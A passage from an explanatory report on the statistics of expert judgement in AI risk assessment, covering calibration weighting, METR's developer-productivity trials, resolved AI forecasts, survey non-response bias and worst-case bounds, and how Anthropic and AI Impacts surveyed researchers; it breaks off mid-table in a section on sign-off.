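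In an early comparison, performance weighting scored higher than equal weighting in 44 of 45 cases. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the researchers had judged the weights using the same formula and the same seed questions that produced them. Cross-validation avoids reusing the questions, because the analyst sets the weights using some of them and scores the combined forecast on the rest.

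Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, tested performance weighting on held-out questions from the same 33 studies. When the same questions were used to set the weights and score the results, performance weighting had a better combined score than equal weighting in 32 studies. On held-out questions it still scored better in 26, because it was more informative, although its statistical accuracy was lower. *Attribution of global foodborne disease to specific foods* reports the same trade-off in a World Health Organization study. Performance weighting had the better combined score in 62% of cases, while equal weighting was slightly more accurate and less informative.

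Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the decision. A narrower forecast is useful for allocating a health budget. For a company deciding whether a model is safe to release, unlikely bad outcomes matter most, and a narrower forecast is more likely to leave them out. Such a company should probably test its experts and publish the scores, but give everyone who isn't clearly miscalibrated the same weight.

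More seed questions make the weights more reliable. Robert Clemen, a prominent critic of the method, suggested in 2008 that it probably needs more than ten. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) applied Cooke's weights to a panel of language models answering exam questions. With five seed questions per subject, the panel answered 85.9% correctly, less than the 86.5% it achieved with a single weight per model across all subjects. With fifty, it reached 87.4% and did better than the simpler scheme.

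But extra questions add little if they all depend on the same thing. The p-value in step 4 assumes the seed questions are independent. If one shared surprise affects all of them, a calibrated expert will miss many at once and look poorly calibrated. In simulations, Calleo found that the standard score could reject up to 68% of calibrated experts when it should have rejected 5%. In three social-science studies, he estimated that 18 to 21 seed questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. If every pair of questions has a correlation of at least 0.25, even thousands of questions can't carry more information than about 15 independent ones.

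An expert's errors on seed questions about AI are likely to be correlated. AI models' scores on tests of coding, mathematics and biology all depend on how fast the models improve in general. An expert who misjudges that pace by a year will be wrong on all of them, so twenty misses would mostly reflect a single mistake.

### METR's trial of coding tools

Anthropic's published surveys about its models contained no seed questions. The best evidence on how well technical workers judge AI's effect on their own work comes from METR's trial with software developers. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, which took about two hours each on average, and forecast how long each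 would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. When AI was allowed, most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

The developers expected AI to reduce their completion time by 24% and afterwards estimated that it had done so by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. Outside experts who were given a description of the experiment were even less accurate, with 34 economics experts predicting a reduction of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts predicting 38%. To encourage accuracy, METR offered most of them up to $50, minus an amount that grew with the square of the error, much as in the Brier score.

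The developers were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take long. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the actual times, both with and without AI. But they misjudged how AI affected those times. A person can therefore judge one aspect of her work well and another badly, and seed questions about task length would not have revealed the developers' error about AI.

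The trial doesn't show that AI slows programmers down in general. The projects were large and mature, and the developers already knew them well, which left less for an assistant to contribute. The size of the slowdown is also uncertain because only 16 developers took part, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 2% to 39%. The finding that developers misjudged the effect is more robust, because the 20% saving they perceived is far outside that interval.

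### What METR has found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) now considers the results unreliable because many developers no longer want to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks to avoid the risk of having to do them unaided. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that AI helps most, so its estimates of how much AI helps are probably too low.

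METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (February 2026) estimates time savings from records of its own staff's work with Claude Code. METR treats the result as a soft upper bound because people use the tool for tasks that suit it. It then surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April.

| Evidence | People | Result with AI |
|---|---|---|
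| First trial, February to June 2025 | 16 developers | 19% more time |
| Second trial, returning developers | 10 | 18% less time (38% less to 9% more) |
| Second trial, new developers | 47 | 4% less time (15% less to 9% more) |
| Transcripts, January 2026 | 7 METR staff | 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks done with Claude Code |
| Survey, early 2026 | 349 technical workers | Median of 3 times faster, producing 1.4 to 2 times the value |

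In the survey, METR (2026) asked separately about speed and value. Someone who uses AI to build an elaborate dashboard in an hour may have saved a week of work on something of little value. Value is harder to estimate, but METR considers it closer to what people want to know when they ask whether AI is accelerating research.

METR asked about value in three ways to see whether people contradicted themselves. The answers were moderately correlated, and METR removed only 10 of 359 respondents for implausible patterns. This shows that most people had a fairly stable impression, but the impression could still be wrong. METR looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of the questions. It could inspect the public output of two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

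The sample may also be unrepresentative. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, though its own staff and their contacts were far more likely to respond. METR's staff reported smaller gains in value than any other group. METR tentatively thinks that knowing about the first trial made its staff more realistic, but it may have made them too sceptical.

The perception gap of about 40 percentage points still holds for those developers and tools, but the slowdown no longer describes AI coding tools. METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than its first trial found, though how much more is unknown. METR knows of no other study that collected self-reports and experimental results from the same people on the same measure, so nobody can say whether people have become better at judging AI's effect on their work.

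### What the trial implies for staff surveys

METR cited its trial as a reason to doubt the Opus 4.6 survey. The trial does undermine a common defence of staff surveys, that people who use a model every day must know how much it helps them.

The trial doesn't provide a correction for Anthropic's numbers. The developers estimated how much time they had saved, whereas Anthropic's staff judged whether a model could do a whole job. The people, models and incentives also differed.

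The developers in the trial overestimated how useful AI was. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, too many of them would have said that the model could replace an entry-level researcher, and the case for ruling that out would be stronger than the survey suggested. So the trial is a reason to treat the survey as weak evidence, but not to think that the model was more capable than the staff believed.

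Anthropic asked what the model could do within three months with better tooling. Answering that is partly a forecast of AI progress, and experts have often underestimated how fast AI would progress.

### AI forecasts that have resolved

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs large studies of expert forecasts, held a tournament on existential risks in 2022 with 169 participants. Some were specialists and others were superforecasters, people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting competitions. By the time of *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. On AI, both groups had given low probabilities to what happened:

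| Outcome | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On the Olympiad question alone, these probabilities give Brier scores of 0.84 for the specialists and 0.95 for the superforecasters. A forecast of 50% would have scored 0.25. But the outcomes of the four questions share a common cause, so the errors are closer to one large surprise than to four separate failures. The forecasters also did not underestimate technology in general, since they expected far more progress on green hydrogen and on capturing carbon dioxide from the air than occurred.

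Across all 38 questions, specialists and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individually, they failed to beat either an algorithm that assumed no change or one that extended the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to the many questions about quantities that change slowly or unlikely events that did not occur. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably more accurate, but it still didn't clearly beat the algorithm that extended the trend.

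Forecasts about biology went wrong in a similar way. For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked 46 experts and 22 superforecasters when AI would match a top team of virologists on a test of troubleshooting experiments. Most said after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had done it by April 2025, within months of the survey.

A more recent miss is less clear. At the end of 2025, the median expert on another of the institute's panels predicted that the best model would score 14% on a hard set of programming problems in 2026, and 33% by the end of 2030. *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. A reader commented below it that this was 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had together solved three, with none solving more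 than one. The experts underestimated the pace of progress, but their forecast for 2026 was off by only a few problems.

Other forecasters have done better over a single year. In *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, found that the median forecast for the mathematics benchmark FrontierMath was 40% and the actual result was 40.7%. Forecasts for several other benchmarks were also fairly close. The main exception was Cybench, the set of hacking exercises, where the median was 20 percentage points too low, which is a problem for anyone relying on forecasts of cyber risk.

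Experts have also erred in the opposite direction. Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology, gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those given mid-2025 language models, 5.2% completed the three core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet, a statistically insignificant difference. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, had asked 77 forecasters to predict the results. The median forecast was 27% with language models and 12% without. Virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off, with medians of 40% and 30%. Superforecasters predicted 16% and 8%.

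Experts have tended to underestimate how well models would do on tests and overestimate how much models would help people with real work. This may be a general pattern, but two trials are too few to establish it, and both used models from 2025. If it holds, threshold judgements will be hard to correct, because whether a model could replace a researcher depends on both its ability and its usefulness in practice. Staff could underestimate the first and overestimate the second, and nobody knows which error is larger.

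### When the harm never scores the expert

All of these tests used outcomes that were known within a few years. The harms that matter most in AI risk assessments are rare, and some may never happen. Suppose one expert puts the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic at 0.3% and another puts it at 1.5%. Each year without an epidemic favours the lower estimate by a factor of only 0.997/0.985, or 1.012, so it would take about 90 such years to favour it by three to one. A single epidemic would favour the higher estimate by five to one, which isn't decisive either.

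The true values of some quantities never become known. For example, an expert might estimate how often criminals with a certain AI model would succeed in attacking a certain kind of company. Even if one attack succeeds, the true rate could still be 10% or 90%. Researchers have four main ways to test such judgements indirectly.

**Nearby seed questions.** A researcher can ask experts about things that resemble the harm but have known answers, such as past attack rates or the results of unpublished evaluations. Anthropic could have asked its sixteen respondents to predict how Opus 4.6 would do on twenty research tasks before anyone ran them. This would identify people who are badly overconfident about the model. The test is less useful the further the seed questions are from the real one, because skill at one kind of prediction may not carry over to another. The developers in METR's trial,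 for example, were good at predicting task times but bad at predicting AI's effect on those same tasks. The choice of questions also matters, since an expert who scores well on easy ones may get undeserved trust.

Forecasters can build up a record on questions that resolve within a year or two, including questions about AI. The evidence on whether such a record identifies good judges of long-term risk is discouraging. In the 2022 tournament, the correlations between short-run accuracy and beliefs about existential risk were all close to zero. In the laboratory study, the most accurate forecasters put the risk of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole group, a small difference given how widely individuals disagreed. Choosing the most accurate forecasters would therefore hardly change the risk estimate. Accurate forecasters may still be better judges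 of long-term risk, but these results don't show which view they would favour.

A coherence check tests whether an expert's probabilities are consistent with one another. In the institute's biosecurity survey, the median expert put the annual risk of an epidemic at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the top virologists on the troubleshooting test. An expert who gives both estimates can give AI at most a 20% chance of matching the virologists in time, because 20% of 1.5% is already 0.3%. Once o3 had matched them, she should have raised her overall estimate towards 1.5%.

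It isn't clear that experts did this. The 77 forecasters in the laboratory study gave their estimates after August 2025, when o3's result was already public, and their median for 2028 was again 0.3%. They were different people answering a slightly different question, and they may have expected better safeguards, so this doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. But it's a reason to ask experts again when a condition in their forecast comes true, instead of assuming they now believe the conditional figure. Coherence checks can only find contradictions, so an expert who believes every AI risk is zero will pass them all. The cyber-risk panel's comparison of each expert's confidence with her distance from the group has the same limitation.

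*Scalable Delphi* proposes two tests that any reliable estimator should pass, even when nobody can check the estimate itself. Its estimates should be accurate and calibrated on similar quantities that researchers can check, and they should respond sensibly to relevant evidence. Failing either test rules an estimator out, but passing both only partly supports its reliability. Agreement with human experts and good reasoning count as additional evidence.

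The paper applied these tests to panels of five instances of the same language model, each playing a different kind of security expert. The researchers hid one AI agent's success rate on a cybersecurity benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from the other agents' results. Across three benchmarks, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true rates at 0.91 to 0.98. Their average errors were 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12 to 20 for using the average of the other results. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and benchmarks, the correlations on two benchmarks became negative, so the panels had been using the names, not just patterns in the numbers.

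This is good evidence that the models can estimate benchmark scores, but weaker evidence for the Delphi procedure, because the benchmark test used a single round with no feedback. The panels were also poor at expressing uncertainty, as their members' plausible ranges contained the true value only 39% to 80% of the time, depending on the benchmark. In a separate exercise, feedback between rounds reduced the average difference between members of the same panel from 2.4 to 0.5 percentage points, but panels running on different models stayed more than 4 points apart. A company would therefore be misled if it treated the final agreement within one panel as a measure of certainty.

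The benchmark test also covers the easier part of the problem, because estimating one agent's score from those of similar agents is mostly interpolation. The largest error on one benchmark came when the hidden agent had outperformed every agent shown to the panel. When the researchers repeated earlier human studies with the models, the models' estimates were close to the human medians for most probabilities but diverged on the number of attackers and how often each would attack. No benchmark measures those quantities, and the human experts also disagreed about them.

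## Missing answers as a statistical problem

Researchers can score only the experts who answer. If those who don't answer hold different views, the published average can be far from what the whole group thinks, even if researchers record every reply accurately and find every respondent well calibrated.

Statisticians distinguish unit non-response, where someone gives no answers at all, from item non-response, where a participant leaves one question unanswered. The missing answer in Anthropic's survey on Opus 4.6 was item non-response, because the sixteenth person took part but never directly answered the key question.

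### Separate counts for separate silences

Suppose a company has 100 researchers and wants to know how many of them think a new model could replace a junior colleague. It invites 80 of them, and 30 fill in the questionnaire. Three say yes and 22 say no. The rest of the picture looks like this:

| What happened | People | How to count them |
|---|---|---|
| Never invited | 20 | Outside the sample |
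| Invited, but never replied | 44 | Non-respondents |
| Declined to take part | 4 | Refusals |
| Started, but gave up early | 2 | Break-offs |
| Took part, but skipped this question | 2 | Item non-response |
| Ticked "don't know" | 3 | An answer of its own |
| Ignored a request to confirm their answer | 5 of the 25 who said yes or no | First answer stands, unconfirmed |
| Did not return for a second survey | 6 of the 30 participants | Attrition |

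The company could report that 12% said yes (3 of 25), or 10% (3 of 30), or just under 4% (3 of 80), or 3% (3 of 100). All four percentages are arithmetically correct, but only the 12% leaves out everyone who gave no view. If the company reports any of the others, it in effect counts some of the missing answers as "no".

These missing answers have different causes and need different remedies. Reminders may reach the 44 people who never replied, some of whom probably never saw the invitation, but not the 20 whom the company left out. The four who refused had seen it, and perhaps distrusted the survey. A skipped question may mean that none of the options fitted. "Don't know" is a finding, and if most specialists tick it, the company shouldn't rest a safety claim on the few who didn't. If the form has no such option, people who are unsure have to guess or skip the question, and nobody can tell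 their guesses from considered answers.

The American Association for Public Opinion Research's *Standard Definitions* (2023) provides standard codes for recording who answered a survey and who did not. Researchers sort everyone on their list into four categories: people they interviewed, eligible people they did not interview, people whose eligibility they don't know, and ineligible people. Within each category they record the reason, such as a refusal, a break-off or a failure to make contact. Someone who opens an online survey and answers nothing counts as having refused.

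Researchers often classify people who don't respond as having unknown eligibility, because a list of students or voters may include some who have moved away. But AAPOR gives a complete and current list of employees as an example where researchers can presume everyone is eligible. A company that polls its own staff therefore has no grounds for leaving non-respondents out of the denominator of its response rate.

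Researchers also have to decide in advance what counts as a completed questionnaire. AAPOR offers several standards, including answering more than 80% of all questions or 100% of the crucial ones. In the example, the two people who skipped the key question may have completed the survey by the first standard but not by the second, so the response rate is 37.5% or 35%, depending on the standard. Anthropic had fifteen completed questionnaires on Opus 4.6 by the second standard.

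AAPOR's codes describe what happened to each person, so researchers also need to count skips and "don't knows" for each important question. AAPOR has no code for an unanswered request to confirm an answer, but it requires surveys with several waves to report the outcome of each wave as well as the cumulative outcome. A follow-up is in effect another wave, so the company in the example should report 25 answers, 20 of them confirmed. A separate guide, AAPOR's *Standard Definitions for Establishment Surveys* (2025), covers surveys of organisations, such as questionnaires sent by a regulator to AI companies.

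### When silence biases the average

Let *r* be the response rate, meaning the share of people who answer. The average for everyone is *r* times the respondents' average plus (1 − *r*) times the non-respondents' average. Subtracting this from the respondents' average gives the error from using the respondents alone:

bias = (1 − *r*) × (mean of respondents − mean of non-respondents)

Suppose 30 of 100 researchers answer, and 10% of them think the model could replace a junior colleague. Of the 70 who do not answer, 20% think so. The true share is 17%, so the bias is 0.7 × (10 − 20), or −7 percentage points.

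A survey with a much higher response rate can be just as wrong. If 90 of 100 people answer and 10% of them say yes, but 80% of the other ten would have said yes, the bias is 0.1 × (10 − 80), which is again −7 points. If the people who don't answer hold the same views as those who do, there is no bias at any response rate.

A low response rate doesn't prove that a survey is biased. In 2008 the survey methodologist Robert Groves and his colleague Emilia Peytcheva brought together 59 studies that had measured non-response bias, and found very little correlation between the bias and the non-response rate. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites this work along with several cases. In one, the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, compared one of its usual five-day surveys, which had a 25% response rate, to a longer and more rigorous survey that reached 50%. The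 results were statistically indistinguishable on 77 of 84 comparisons and differed by 4 to 8 points on the other seven. In another, a Belgian health survey had a higher response rate than either Pew survey, at 61%, but its estimate of the number of people in poor health was 19% lower than that of a census that nearly everyone answered.

Missing answers bias a survey when the thing that makes people answer also affects what they say. Volunteers are more likely to answer surveys, so surveys overstate how much volunteering there is, and the overstatement tends to grow as response rates fall. Weighting the sample by age or sex can't fix this, because volunteers are also more likely to respond within each of those groups. Pew Research Center finds large errors on volunteering but not on party or religion, and reports that phone polls overstate membership of sports and recreation clubs by about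 16 points.

A survey of experts on AI risk is probably more like the volunteering case, because the invitation usually mentions the subject, and an expert who worries about AI has more reason to spend an hour on it than one who finds the topic silly. The response rate still limits the size of the error. If 95% of people answer a yes-or-no question, the missing answers can shift the result by at most five percentage points, but if only 10% answer, they can shift it by up to 90.

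The National Research Council warns that extraordinary efforts to get replies from reluctant people can even increase the bias on some questions. In two large American surveys, the quality of some answers also fell as people became less likely to respond. *Issues Facing the Field* (2008) argues that researchers and the public have learned to treat response rates as a mark of quality, though they are poor indicators of error.

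It is often better to try very hard to reach a small random sample of the people who didn't reply. In the example with 70 silent researchers, the company could pick 20 of them at random and talk to each in person. If four say yes, that suggests 20% for all 70, and the combined estimate is 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 20% = 17%. This works only if nearly all of the 20 reply, since otherwise the company has the same non-response problem on a smaller scale.

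US government guidelines call for an analysis of non-response bias when fewer than 80% of people are likely to respond to a survey, or fewer than 70% to answer a particular question. Anthropic's key question received fifteen answers out of sixteen, an item response rate of 94%, which is excellent by the usual standards of survey research.

### Three ways for data to go missing

Rubin (1976), in *Inference and Missing Data*, worked out when an analyst may ignore the process that caused data to be missing. Statisticians have since sorted these processes into three types, which van Buuren explains with a faulty weighing scale in *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR*. A laboratory measuring the concentration of a toxin in a batch of samples could encounter all three.

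Data are missing completely at random if every value has the same chance of being lost. This happens, for example, when a technician drops a rack of tubes that she filled in no particular order. The laboratory then has fewer measurements, but their average is still an unbiased estimate.

Data are, confusingly, called "missing at random" if the chance of losing a value differs between groups that the analyst can identify but is the same within each group. Suppose a laboratory runs 50 samples through a new machine and 50 through an old one that loses half of its readings. The new machine's samples average 10 units and the old machine's average 20. The 75 surviving readings average 13.3, which is too low because the old machine's samples are under-represented. But the laboratory knows which machine it used for each sample, so it can average each machine's readings separately and weight the two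 averages equally, which gives the correct answer of 15.

Data are missing not at random if the chance of losing a value depends on the value itself, even after the analyst accounts for everything she knows. If five samples contain 10, 20, 30, 40 and 100 units, and the detector fails above 50, the laboratory will record an average of 25 when the true average is 40. Nothing in the four readings shows that the fifth was high. The laboratory has to learn how the detector fails, or dilute the sample and measure it again.

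Answers to a staff survey can go missing in the same three ways. A spam filter might block invitations regardless of who they were for. The infrastructure team might be busy and reply less often, which the company can correct for by weighting the replies, since it knows everyone's team. Or people who think the model is dangerous might stay silent because the form asks for their name. Weighting by team won't solve that, because the worried people in each team are the ones who are missing. In such cases, Van Buuren recommends finding out more about the causes of the non-response, or recalculating the result under different assumptions about the missing answers (a what-if analysis).

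Researchers who survey AI experts often suspect that their data are missing not at random. *Experts Disagree on How to Fight AI Disinformation* (2026) covers 54 specialists and warns that people already worried about AI-driven disinformation may have been more willing to take part, which would inflate its estimate of the threat. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026) asked researchers in AI safety and ethics about the use of human studies in their field. Those who volunteered for interviews probably liked such studies already, so the strongest sceptics may be missing. Both warnings sound right, but neither gives the size of the error, which would require the views of people who didn't answer.

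### Bounds that assume nothing

The economist Charles Manski studied how much one can conclude from incomplete data without assuming anything about the missing values. For a yes-or-no question, the method is to fill in every missing answer first with "no" and then with "yes". If *k* of *n* people said yes and *m* gave no answer, the true share of yes answers is between *k*/*n* and (*k* + *m*)/*n*.

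Of the sixteen people asked about Opus 4.6, fifteen ended up at "no" and one did not answer. The share who would have said yes is therefore either 0% or 6.25% (1 in 16), whatever the sixteenth person's reason for not answering, so there is no need to decide whether the answer was missing at random.

The same approach gives an upper limit for the average probability. All fifteen put the chance below 50%, and the missing person's estimate could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. The average for the sixteen is therefore below (15 × 50 + 100)/16, or about 53%. If the sixteenth person had also said "unlikely", the limit would have been 50%. The missing answer raises the limit by only about three points, and the range was already far too wide because of the answer options Anthropic offered.

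Worst-case bounds quickly become useless as more answers go missing. If a company invites 40 people and gets 15 "no" answers and 25 silences, the share who would say yes is somewhere between 0% and 62.5%. To narrow that range, the company has to assume something about the silent people, and the bounds show how much the conclusion depends on that assumption.

Worst-case bounds are also useful for checking other people's tables. Saeri and colleagues report that 43.1% of their experts are in North America, but the regions they list add up to only 211 of the 272 people. The true share could be between 33% and 56%, depending on how many of the other 61 are in North America.

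### What zero yeses can rule out

The bounds apply to the sixteen people in the survey. To draw conclusions about the rest of the staff, a researcher also has to allow for chance in who was sampled. If a share *p* of a large staff would say yes, and she picks *n* of them at random, the chance that none of them says yes is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If none does, the one-sided 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which this chance drops to 5%, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or roughly 3/*n*.

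| Result | Share of yes in the sample | 95% upper limit for the staff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 of 16 | 0% | 17.1% |
| 0 of 15 | 0% | 18.1% |
| 1 of 16 | 6.25% | 26.4% |

Leaving out the missing answer raises the limit by one percentage point. If the missing answer would have been yes, the limit rises by nine points, which would hardly make a reassuring survey alarming.

All of these limits assume a random sample. The formula multiplies the same probability sixteen times, which is valid only if each person is drawn independently from the whole staff. Suppose 20% of a company's researchers would say yes. A random sample of sixteen would contain no yes answers only about 3% of the time. But if everyone who would say yes works in two teams, and the company recruits participants only from the other teams, it will never get a yes answer, and the 17% limit will be too low.

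Anthropic chose its respondents deliberately, from particular channels and roles. This may well give a better spread of experience than a random sample of sixteen, but it means the 17% and 18% are only a guide to how little sixteen answers could show, even at best.

The missing answer weakens a claim of unanimity far more than it affects any of these numbers. An average can still be estimated without one answer, with a slightly wider margin of error, but a claim about everyone needs everyone's answer. It is false that all sixteen people answered "no", and nobody knows whether all sixteen believed it. This matters because readers treat unanimity as a special kind of evidence. If they hear that fifteen of sixteen engineers think a bridge is safe, they will naturally want to ask the sixteenth what is wrong with it, but they won't ask if the company reports that no engineer had doubts.

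### How much silence reveals

Anyone who fills in a missing answer is guessing what silence means. Bayes' rule gives the probability that the guess is right. Suppose a company sends a draft conclusion to its experts, and 80% of them agree. Suppose also that 40% of those who agree don't bother to reply, and that 60% of those who disagree don't reply either, perhaps because objecting is awkward.

Suppose 80 of 100 experts agree and 20 disagree, and that 40% of those who agree and 60% of those who disagree stay silent. Then 32 of the silent experts agree and 12 disagree, so a silent expert agrees with probability 32/(32 + 12), or about 73%. Of the 56 who reply, 48 agree, or about 86%. The company therefore sees more support than the true 80%, because the silent experts are more sceptical than those who reply.

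A silent expert has a 73% probability of agreeing, which is lower than the 80% that the company would assign to an expert picked at random. Silence is therefore mild evidence of disagreement, and most silent experts agree only because most experts do.

Silence can also be evidence of agreement. If 80% of people agree, and people write back mainly to complain, so that 60% of those who agree stay silent but only 20% of those who disagree do, then a silent person agrees with probability 48/(48 + 4), or 92%. Whether silence is reassuring depends on how easy it is to object, and a company can change that. Silence will be weaker evidence of agreement if the deadline is the evening before a release, or if people have to object in a reply-all thread that includes the chief executive.

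Even when each silent person probably agrees, it can be unlikely that they all do. If ten silent people each have a 73% chance of agreeing, independently of one another, the chance that all ten agree is about 4%. A company could reasonably assume that any one of them agrees and still almost certainly be wrong to report that nobody disagreed. Some organisations agree beforehand that silence until a deadline will count as approval. This rule determines what the organisation may do, but the experts' beliefs remain as uncertain as before.

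It is hard to find out how non-response rates differ between experts with different opinions, because that requires knowing the opinions of people who didn't answer. The organisers of a Delphi panel can estimate these rates from what the dropouts said in earlier rounds, although some of them may have changed their minds before they left.

In Anthropic's case, the other four dissenters all put the chance below 50% after the follow-up, so the fifth probably would have too. But four is a small sample, and the fifth, who never gave a direct answer, may differ from those who did. Anthropic could reasonably have published this inference next to the count of fifteen, labelled as a guess.

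### AI Impacts' surveys of researchers

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed researchers about the future of AI since 2016, and journalists often quote the results as what AI researchers believe. Its survey had 738 participants in 2022 and 2,778 in 2023. The group collected answers for its fourth survey in December 2024 and published them in September 2026.

According to Portfolio.hu's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published in 2023 at six leading venues. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and kept 1,580 of them after removing people it had invited by mistake. 1,489 people estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. Their average estimate was 18.2%, and 51% of them put the chance at 10% or more.

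The response rate is also uncertain, because it depends on how many non-respondents were eligible. Nearly a quarter of those who replied (472 of 2,052) should not have been invited. If the same share of non-respondents were ineligible, about 15,300 invitations went to eligible people, and the 1,580 eligible replies are again about 10% of that number. If almost all non-respondents were eligible, the rate is closer to 8%. AAPOR has a category for unknown eligibility for this reason.

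With 1,489 answers, the sampling error on the 51% is about plus or minus 2.5 points. Non-response could matter far more. If the 90% who did not answer would have put the chance of catastrophe at 10% on average, the average for everyone would be about 11%. If they would have put it at 25%, the overall average would be about 24%. The worst-case bounds on the share of eligible researchers who see at least a 10% chance are about 5% and 95%. The answers alone cannot rule out either extreme, though both are implausible.

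AI Impacts looked for signs of bias in its 2023 survey by comparing how often different groups of researchers took part, and found that most groups responded at similar rates. A large gap between, say, students and professors would have been a warning. But the comparison tests only characteristics that AI Impacts could see for everyone on its list. It can't show whether worried professors were more likely to reply than relaxed ones, which is the kind of bias most people suspect in a survey about AI risk. Calling a random sample of non-respondents would be a more direct test.

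Some researchers were never invited to take the survey. AI Impacts thinks that people at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies publish less and less at the venues it drew from. The response rate covers only people who were invited, so it wouldn't fall even if nobody at Anthropic or OpenAI had received an invitation. For anyone who wants the views of the people building the most capable models, this gap may matter more than the 90% who didn't reply.

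The wording of the questions may be a larger source of uncertainty than non-response. The researchers gave a 50% chance that machines will do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When AI Impacts asked when every occupation could be automated, the answer was 2098. These slightly different questions produced answers 56 years apart, and it is hard to imagine that the researchers who did not respond could shift either date by that much.

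The surveys are good evidence that many published AI researchers take the risk seriously. At least 750 people put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% or more, whatever the non-respondents think. The surveys are much weaker evidence that the typical researcher takes the risk seriously, and the figure of 18.2% is less precise than it looks.

### Anthropic's survey of its own engineers

In August 2025 Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers about how they used Claude. *How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* (Anthropic, 2025) reports an average productivity gain of 50%, up from 20% a year earlier. This was a study of working life rather than a safety assessment, but Anthropic disclosed much more about how it found these respondents than it did for its surveys on the entry-level researcher threshold.

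Anthropic recruited people through posts in several Slack channels, which brought in 68 responses. It also picked 20 teams from across the company and messaged five to ten people in each. Of the 207 people messaged, 64 responded, or 31%. The Slack posts have no response rate because nobody knows how many people read them.

The bias formula shows how much non-response could distort the average for the 207 people. Suppose the 64 who replied gained 50% on average and the 143 who didn't gained only 20%. The average for all 207 would be about 29%. Anthropic thought that people who were especially engaged with Claude, or had strong opinions about it in either direction, may have been more likely to respond. It interviewed the first 53 people who responded, and they may have been even keener.

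An easy check would be to compare the Slack volunteers' answers with those of the people Anthropic messaged. If enthusiasm drives participation, the volunteers should report larger gains, since they came forward without a personal request. A small difference would be mildly reassuring, although people in both groups chose to answer.

Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* was not anonymous, and its first question is the respondent's name. Anthropic acknowledged that employees may therefore have exaggerated how much Claude helps them, and recommended anonymous data collection in future. The answer options for current productivity range from "I get less done than before" to a gain of more than 100%, with no "don't know" option. Given how badly METR's developers misjudged their own speed, "don't know" may have been the most accurate answer for many respondents. Optional questions let people explain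 some of their answers, but those who didn't know how much faster they were still had to choose a range or leave the question blank.

Anthropic compared the replies with records that don't depend on who answers surveys. It analysed 200,000 transcripts from its coding tool and found that Claude was doing harder tasks with less human input than six months earlier. It also reported that engineers merged 67% more changes to the code per day when the company adopted the tool. These records support the claim that Claude had become more useful, but they can't confirm the 50% figure, because more merged code isn't the same as more valuable work, and the transcripts cover only the occasions when people chose to use the tool.

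Collecting names does let a researcher remind people who haven't replied, compare the teams of those who did and didn't answer, and ask someone about an inconsistent reply. A fully anonymous form allows none of this. The usual compromise is for an outside party to give each employee a random code and keep the list that links codes to names. The company sees the answers but not who gave them, while the outside party can see who hasn't replied and pass on a question to the person behind any code. This would have let Anthropic ask its sixteenth respondent the original question again without anyone at the company learning who it was.

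## Sign-off, and when silence counts as agreement

Once an AI company has collected its experts' answers, somebody has to approve the report that uses them. Sign-off is a recorded approval of a text or conclusion by a named person or body. Its value depends on what the signatory was asked to approve, though it seems more reliable than an unsigned survey answer. Organisers often count people who never reply as having approved too, which requires several more assumptions.

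### Five meanings of one signature

Suppose a company's risk report contains this sentence: "None of the 40 novices in our trial made the toxin, our adviser Dr Osei thinks a novice is unlikely to succeed, and we therefore consider the risk low and will release the model." People could sign it and mean quite different things:

| What the signer means | Who might sign | What the signature leaves open |
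|---|---|---|
| The facts are right | The person who ran the trial | Whether 40 novices are enough to show anything |
| My words are fairly reported | Dr Osei | Whether she thinks the risk is low |
| I share the conclusion | A toxicologist who has read all the evidence | Whether the company should release the model |
| I authorise the decision | The chief executive | Whether the conclusion is true |
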